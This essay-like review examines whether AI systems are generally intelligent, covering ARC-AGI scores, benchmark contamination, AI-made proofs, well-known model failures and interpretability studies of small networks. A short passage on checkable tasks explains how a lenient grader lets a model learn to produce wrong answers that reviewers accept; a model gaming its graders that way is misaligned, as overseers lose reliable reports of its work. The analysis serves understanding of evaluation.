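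The scaling claims could still be true in the contingent world. Epoch AI sees no obstacle in principle to training on every kind of task, and expects capabilities to keep improving broadly in that world for as long as developers can pay for the training. A system trained on nearly everything people do could count as generally intelligent by the working definition. But its developers would have to identify each skill and find data for it, and do the same for new kinds of work as they appeared.

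### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects that route to general intelligence altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula is

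intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice, both measured in bits. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a task's shortest solution that the practice examples don't supply. If two systems become equally good at the same task, but one needed 1,000 bits of priors and experience and the other needed 100,000, the first counts as a hundred times as intelligent on that task. A system that could learn any job but needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would satisfy the working definition of general intelligence and do badly on Chollet's.

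Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test on this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only concepts young children understand, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialist knowledge should give little advantage.

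ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview version of OpenAI's o3, with very high compute | 87.5% |
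| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2 with added software from the start-up Poetiq | 75% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100% |

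These scores were measured on different sets of puzzles and under different limits on computing, so small differences between them mean little. The figures for December 2026 are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the spring score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Success on one version of ARC-AGI was a poor guide to success on the next. The o3 model that OpenAI released in 2025 scored only about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.5 initially scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score was low partly because the launch rules squared the ratio of a person's moves to the model's, so a model that needed ten times as many moves as a person earned 1 per cent for the level instead of 10.

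Narrow systems can also score surprisingly well. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, got 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Neither system could hold a conversation or write a program, so a moderate score is no evidence of general intelligence.

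The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to dismiss. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. Measured in moves, Astra learned with the efficiency that Chollet had said was missing.

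Astra's two scores come from the same model with different software around it. Under ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. OpenAI's set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a similar change tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a famous problem in graph theory but did badly at the games.

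Chollet objects to this kind of special help. In an article in The Decoder, he argued that ordinary people need no instructions or tools for a new task, so a generally intelligent system shouldn't need hand-made prompts. His objection is fair for software written for one test, but it has less force against a general-purpose memory, since people also keep their train of thought between moves. Adding such a memory is also well within what the moderate scaling claim allows.

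In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics card. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It learned each game without changing the model's weights. Frieder found that no single component explained the result, which depended on many design and training choices.

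ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as generally intelligent. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal that somebody chose. The organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Leaks, practice and the problem of measuring novelty

In all such tests, a model may have seen the questions before, because public benchmarks are often copied onto websites that end up in training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both. Leakage therefore raised some models' scores, but it was not the main reason for high scores.

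Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar questions. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe this as a new form of contamination. In one example, a Gemini model working on an ARC puzzle referred to the grid's numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Its training data evidently included ARC material. Practising on public examples is not dishonest, but it means that a high score may reflect either a general ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles or familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

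To choose between them, researchers would need to measure how new a task is to a given model, but they have no agreed way to do it. Chollet's formula includes such a measure, but it relies on the length of the shortest possible program, which no algorithm can calculate in general. Outsiders also don't know what the leading models were trained on. Epoch AI suggests checking whether performance on a very unusual benchmark follows the general factor, but concedes that nobody knows what counts as unusual for a model. A task that is unusual for people may be routine for a model, and vice versa.

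### New mathematics and physics

Open problems avoid the worst of this, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the early approach, and thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

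There have been many impressive AI proofs, not just one that could be a lucky match between a problem and a method. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

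Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If AI simply searched through enormous numbers of cases until it found an exception to a conjecture, as a sceptic might suspect, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results.

According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9 per cent. No human mathematician could do that across so many fields, but the model made no progress on the rest. The sample doesn't show whether the remaining problems needed a different kind of thinking or just more time.

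These solutions may recombine known techniques, as most human mathematics does. The experiment with chained string functions suggests that training can teach models to combine old skills in new ways, so a model that has memorised techniques, rather than just answers, can still solve new problems. The results are strong evidence that abilities generalise to new problems within mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they generalise from mathematics to tasks such as running a hospital.

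In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The model had no proof checker to tell it, as it worked, whether it had succeeded. But somebody had already turned each problem into a well-defined calculation, which is often much of a physicist's job.

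### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A reliable checker is valuable even when a model is usually wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 10 are right. Lean rejects all 990 wrong ones, leaving only correct proofs. A human or AI reviewer who wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad attempts would let through about 50 of them along with the 10 good ones:

share of accepted attempts that are right = 10 / (10 + 49.5) ≈ 17 per cent

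The same arithmetic applies in training. If a developer rewards every attempt that the reviewer accepts, about five-sixths of the rewards go to wrong answers, and the model learns to produce wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. This is a plausible reason to expect abilities to grow fastest where answers are easy to check.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The recent acceleration in Epoch AI's measures fits their description because it was concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI systems' disappointing results in original AI research fit it too.

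Zhu's data may seem to contradict this. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks represent paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, and they didn't form a separate factor. Models that did well on academic tests generally did well on these too. Zhu found that several factors together predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark slightly better than one general index did, but this was equally true of the academic benchmarks.

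However, correlations between test scores don't measure how fast each score rises. If three successive models get 20, 50 and 90 per cent on mathematics and 20, 22 and 25 per cent on research planning, both tests rank the models in the same order, but the gap between the two scores grows from zero to 65 points. Models can therefore show a strong general factor even as the gap between their abilities widens. Benchmarks of professional work also leave out the tasks that are hardest to judge, because the answers have to be marked.

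Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting have plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right answers. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) expects intelligence to be worth less on the problems that remain. A cancer drug trial, for example, takes years however clever its designer is. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden cures, but human scientists have to wait for the trial too. Slow feedback limits any intelligence, so it doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence unless people learn more than the system from the same few results.

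Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with less clear-cut answers by having another model grade each attempt against a list of criteria. A medical answer, for instance, might earn points for naming the likely diagnosis and mentioning a dangerous alternative. This works only to the extent that someone can write down the criteria and the grading model applies them correctly. Errors in either bring back the problem of rewarding wrong answers.

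Researchers could test transfer directly by taking two copies of one pretrained model and training one of them by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming alone. Both copies would then write research plans, legal strategies or essays, and experts would compare the results without knowing which copy had produced them. If the experts clearly preferred the trained copy's work, that would show that practice on checkable tasks improves open-ended work. If they had no preference, developers would need to find good training signals for open-ended work itself.

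## What failures show

The AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 are successors of GPT-3, which couldn't find its way through a maze of about five rooms. Sceptics cite such failures as signs of a limit to deep learning, and supporters reply that the next model will fix them. Each side has been right about some failures, so it helps to know which ones suggest a real limit.

### When an error is evidence of a limit

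An error is better evidence of a limit if it follows from a known mechanism, because we can then ask whether a larger model would have the same mechanism. It is also better evidence if someone predicted it. Anyone who asks a model enough questions will find some it gets wrong, so an error found afterwards might have occurred even without a limit. The error should persist as models grow, since otherwise scaling fixes it. The test's format must not explain the error either, because a model that runs out of room for its answer may still have been able to solve the problem.

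Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. Suppose two models add pairs of random two-digit numbers and get similar scores. One uses the right method but has a one-in-four chance of writing the wrong digit in each column, so it gets 0.75², or about 56 per cent, of the sums right. The other makes no random errors but never carries, so it is right only when the last digits add up to 9 or less, which is true of 55 per cent of pairs.

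| Model | All sums | Sums with no carry | Most common answer over many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, frequent slips | 56% | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| No slips, no carrying | 55% | 100% | 55% |

The two models have almost the same overall score, but the careless one needs only a way to check its work, while the other has to learn something new. Poor performance still matters because general intelligence includes getting tasks done, and a model that gets 44 per cent of its sums wrong is too unreliable to do an accountant's job.

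### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". It trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". It used 30 versions of each fact, all in the same order, then asked the model about the fact in both orders.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
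|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. This was true for versions of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and it remained true when the training data included other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible.

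The problem was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The reversal curse probably arises because training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to predict B from A, and nothing in the loss rewards predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions. One block of a weight matrix stores the forward facts and another would have to store the reverse ones, but training in only the forward direction leaves the second block at zero.

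If this is the cause, changing what the model has to predict should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 per cent of reversed questions right on a task where Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversal.

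*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that the failure persisted in small models trained on 39,800 sentences about invented entities. The sentences gave nearly every fact in both directions, but left out the reverse of 200 facts. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on those 200. Training them to fill in hidden parts of each sentence raised the score to almost 100 per cent, but only if they sometimes had to predict the first entity from the second. Even then, the models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

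The reversal curse has a known mechanism, it didn't shrink in larger models, and the wording of the questions doesn't explain it. It is good evidence that next-token training doesn't teach a model everything its data imply. It is weaker evidence against general intelligence, because a model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Developers can also add reversed or reworded text to the training data, an ordinary addition that is consistent with the moderate scaling claim.

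### Altered school problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Other versions added conditions or an irrelevant remark. In one with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

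| Model, 2024 | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They cited the lower scores in the second column and the variation in scores between versions of the same questions.

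Those two results only weakly support the conclusion. If a model had an 81 per cent chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions would vary by about 4 points (one standard deviation) through luck alone. Phi-3-mini's scores varied by about 3. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that Mirzadeh and colleagues had also used the wrong statistical test for the drop. Mirzadeh's team accepts that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

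The irrelevant remarks are a more serious problem, because the drops in accuracy are far too large to be luck. Models did no better on the whole when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to the same question without the remark. This counts against the explanation that they merely assume, as a reader might, that any remark in a school problem matters. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding the plainly irrelevant sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model would answer wrongly.

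The weakness shrinks as models improve. The remark lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 63 points and o1-preview's by 15. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra could correctly solve 49 of 50 research calculations in physics. Those problems contained no deliberate distractions, so the result doesn't show that the weakness has gone. But a system that only matched school problems to stored solutions couldn't have solved them.

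### The puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested how reasoning models perform on four puzzles as the puzzles get larger. Four of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic also worked on this paper. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move.

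The models' accuracy fell to zero on all four puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the tests. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks needs

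10 × (2¹⁵ − 1) ≈ 328,000 tokens

while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write only 64,000. Some models said that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. Lawsen also noticed that in another of the puzzles, about crossing a river with a boat for three, the versions with six or more pairs of people have no solution. The study had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

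Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but their other replies were stronger. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. They also failed on river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data, so a model that writes one may be doing little more than recalling it.

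The sharp fall is still poor evidence that reasoning breaks down. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, while one relying on rules of thumb would fail abruptly. But the Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so a solver that always used the right algorithm but got one move in 200 wrong would solve 86 per cent of puzzles with five disks, 28 per cent with eight and under 1 per cent with ten.

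Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more realistic version. They suppose that small errors in attention add up over a long task until they push the model to a wrong token. If there are two directions in which it can plausibly go wrong, their formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. The general formula agreed closely with the results of most of their tests, which covered eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, although it failed completely in one case. On this account the collapse is a failure of performance, as with the careless adder.

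Models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing that takes only 11, and accumulated noise can't explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. That would be a failure of competence, and it supports their case better than the well-known collapse in accuracy on harder puzzles does.

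Models in 2026 still fail on large puzzles when they have to write out the solution without running code. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, and accuracy often fell by more than half once the puzzles passed a certain size. The GPT-6 models had similar trouble with the long swapping problems in StateBench. Models that are allowed to run code have little trouble with either kind of task.

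### Hallucination

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed an explanation. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got a different wrong date each time.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model that gave reasonable probabilities to true statements and almost none to false ones could be used to tell true from false. So where the training data don't make that possible, a model that has learned to produce plausible text must sometimes produce falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai's team showed that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays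 wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 0.1 points and honesty is worth none. Kalai's team suggested telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with probability p of being right is worth

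p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

OpenAI's figures from 2025 show that the ranking of two models can depend on how they are scored. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, which puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each mistake loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

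Hallucination therefore has a known mechanism, and making a model larger doesn't remove it, since some facts will always be rare. But the proof covers only models that imitate their training text, not ones that decline to answer, so hallucination isn't inevitable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy before the later stages of training and matched it less closely afterwards. This suggests that the model had information about its own uncertainty and that the later training taught it not to use that information.

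Progress since then has been uneven. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a test that takes off a point for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most right answers, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time instead of declining. The proof checker Lean catches errors in the mathematical proofs of 2026 that it checks, but most facts have no such checker.

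### The record of "models cannot"

In January 2022 Yann LeCun predicted that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions of this kind. LeCun's explanation was wrong because text contains enough indirect evidence about tables.

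In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse noted that GPT-3 couldn't reverse long words and struggled with mazes described in words, even when they had only about five positions.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it reported that the model could recover fewer than 1 per cent of common words from their reversed spelling. The model received words as tokens of several letters and had to answer immediately, without spelling them out. A reasoning model can first write the letters one by one, which turns even a long word into a short list. Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 reversed short lists reliably but made more mistakes as the lists grew. These results therefore refute Skalse's claim for ordinary words, but not for sequences of arbitrary length.

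In 2023 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and other models could find routes through sets of connected rooms. The models often invented doors or went in loops. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it would be very surprising if it failed to solve a five-room maze.

Claims about planning have had a similar history. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued from 2022 that language models can't plan. GPT-4 solved about a third of their block-stacking problems, and almost none when the actions had meaningless names. In 2024 o1-preview solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the renamed ones. These results mostly refuted the claim, but the gap between the two scores shows that familiar wording still helped a great deal.

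Other claims about what models can't do have held up. Models trained to predict the next token still often fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B", make mistakes in long exact calculations without code, and don't retain what they learn in use if their weights are frozen. Each of these failures follows from a specific feature of how developers train or run the models. Most of the claims that proved wrong were about what a model could do when answering immediately, and chain of thought lets it work through intermediate steps first.

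### Patching or general improvement

François Chollet explains the failed claims differently. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares maintaining language models to whack-a-mole, because developers fix failing prompts one at a time without fixing the cause. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the trick question with equal weights was so common in its training data. Developers then corrected its answer. Chollet says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers, and that even corrected prompts fail again when they are changed slightly.

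New variants of a famous question can help show whether a model has improved in general or developers have only patched that question. If developers have only patched it, the model should fail the variants about as often as older models did. If the model has improved in general, it should fail them less often and also do better on kinds of question that nobody had complained about. The best test gives the model and an older one the same variants, written after the newer model's release.

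GSM-Symbolic comes close to this. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a month before Apple published the altered problems, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. Yet o1-preview scored 94 per cent on the problems with two added conditions, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o, and 77 per cent on those with an irrelevant remark, compared with 63 per cent. OpenAI had certainly trained o1-preview heavily on mathematics, but that is broader than correcting its answers to particular prompts.

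Chollet also goes too far in claiming that larger models have made no progress on these underlying problems. His example of a program that networks fail to learn exactly is addition, which he says language models get right about 70 per cent of the time. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two small models from 2024 were almost perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. Chollet's point about familiarity is better supported, as the disguised planning problems and the short river crossings show.

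### Arguments that would rule people out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Skalse's essay that if an argument of this kind would also show that people are not generally intelligent, it must be faulty and shouldn't change anyone's mind about neural networks. Skalse had argued that GPT-3 must be relying on memory because it could play chess but not solve a maze. Shah answered that Skalse could presumably play chess but not fold a protein, even if someone explained the rules to him. He added that people can navigate in three dimensions but would struggle in ten, which by the same reasoning would mean they had only memorised some tricks for three.

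Skalse replied that he could fold a protein if it had about as many possibilities as chess, and that he could manage ten dimensions with effort. He also objected, as he had about structured symbols, that the comparison assumes brains and networks are alike. If they differ, an argument could hold for networks but not for people.

Shah accepted that such a difference might exist, but said that the difference would then be the reason for doubt, and the original argument would add nothing. This seems right, because a claim about what gradient descent can't produce needs its own evidence.

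People share some of the best-known failures. Few could write out the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Children also use irrelevant numbers. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 pupils aged about seven to nine that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an answer. People mostly don't share the reversal curse. They recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, but someone who has learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can usually say who directed it.

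## Looking inside trained networks

The careless adder and the adder that never carries get almost the same score on random sums, and it takes well-chosen sums to tell them apart. Someone who could read the method from the weights wouldn't have to guess which sums to try, and could say more about untested cases. Adding column by column works for numbers of any length, unlike a collection of special-case rules, which fails wherever none of the rules applies.

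Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. A developer can record every number in a network as it runs, so the hard part is finding out what they mean.

### A network that adds on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained one small network almost completely. It was a single-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 110 + 5 = 2. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

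The network turned out to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock face, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60, and 60 degrees points to 2. The network does the same on a face with 113 positions:

1. It converts the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
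2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One value of k would not be enough, because some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. If all five values of k count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the wrong one gets about 1.4.

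Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. Of the 512 neurons (the units in the layer's small processing network), 433 each mostly followed a single frequency. They then removed parts of the activity and measured the effect, a technique called ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that carried the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) from uniform guessing.

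Nobody had built trigonometry into the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures, so the method isn't limited to models that predict symbols. However, the rule has a narrow range. If a symbol for the number 113 were added, the network would have to learn an angle for it.

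### How the network stopped memorising

The network first memorized the answers to its training sums. It soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't trained on, and this hardly changed for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those other sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used what they knew about the finished network to study earlier stages of its training. They measured the loss with only the five clock frequencies left in the output, to see how well the clock method worked by itself. They also measured the loss on training sums with those frequencies removed, to see how well the network could still do from memory.

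| Passes through the data | Accuracy on new sums | Loss using only the clock | Training loss without the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was therefore coming to rely on the clock method long before its test score rose. The score jumped when the network lost its memorized answers, which had been interfering with the clock method on new sums.

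The researchers attribute the switch to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. The clock can solve the task with smaller weights than a stored list can, so weight decay gradually favours it. This is a soft inductive bias of the kind Wilson describes. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never made the switch.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) derived a test from this explanation. A stored list needs larger weights as the number of sums grows, but a rule doesn't, so memorising should need smaller weights than the rule when there are few enough sums. The researchers took a network that had learned the rule and continued training it on a much smaller set of sums, and it went back to memorising, as predicted.

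Nanda's measures show that a sudden jump in a score can come from a gradual change inside the network. But they couldn't have been used to forecast the jump, because the researchers learned which frequencies to track only by examining the finished network. The researchers also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### A board inside a game-playing network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so one move can change many squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The network received only the names of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

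The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate model that learns to read some fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The probes misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights.

But a probe can find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe read a flipped disc, then checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions matched the altered board, with about 0.1 mistakes per position. There would have been about 2.7 if the alteration had made no difference. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have been recalling similar games.

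The first probes had to be fairly complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple weighted sums were enough if the probe classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong categories.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns a new task. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and had it label the remaining games. If it relied on the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that led to the same board. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one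 that had never seen the game scored 0.708. Four other network designs scored higher with Othello training than without it, but none came close to 1.

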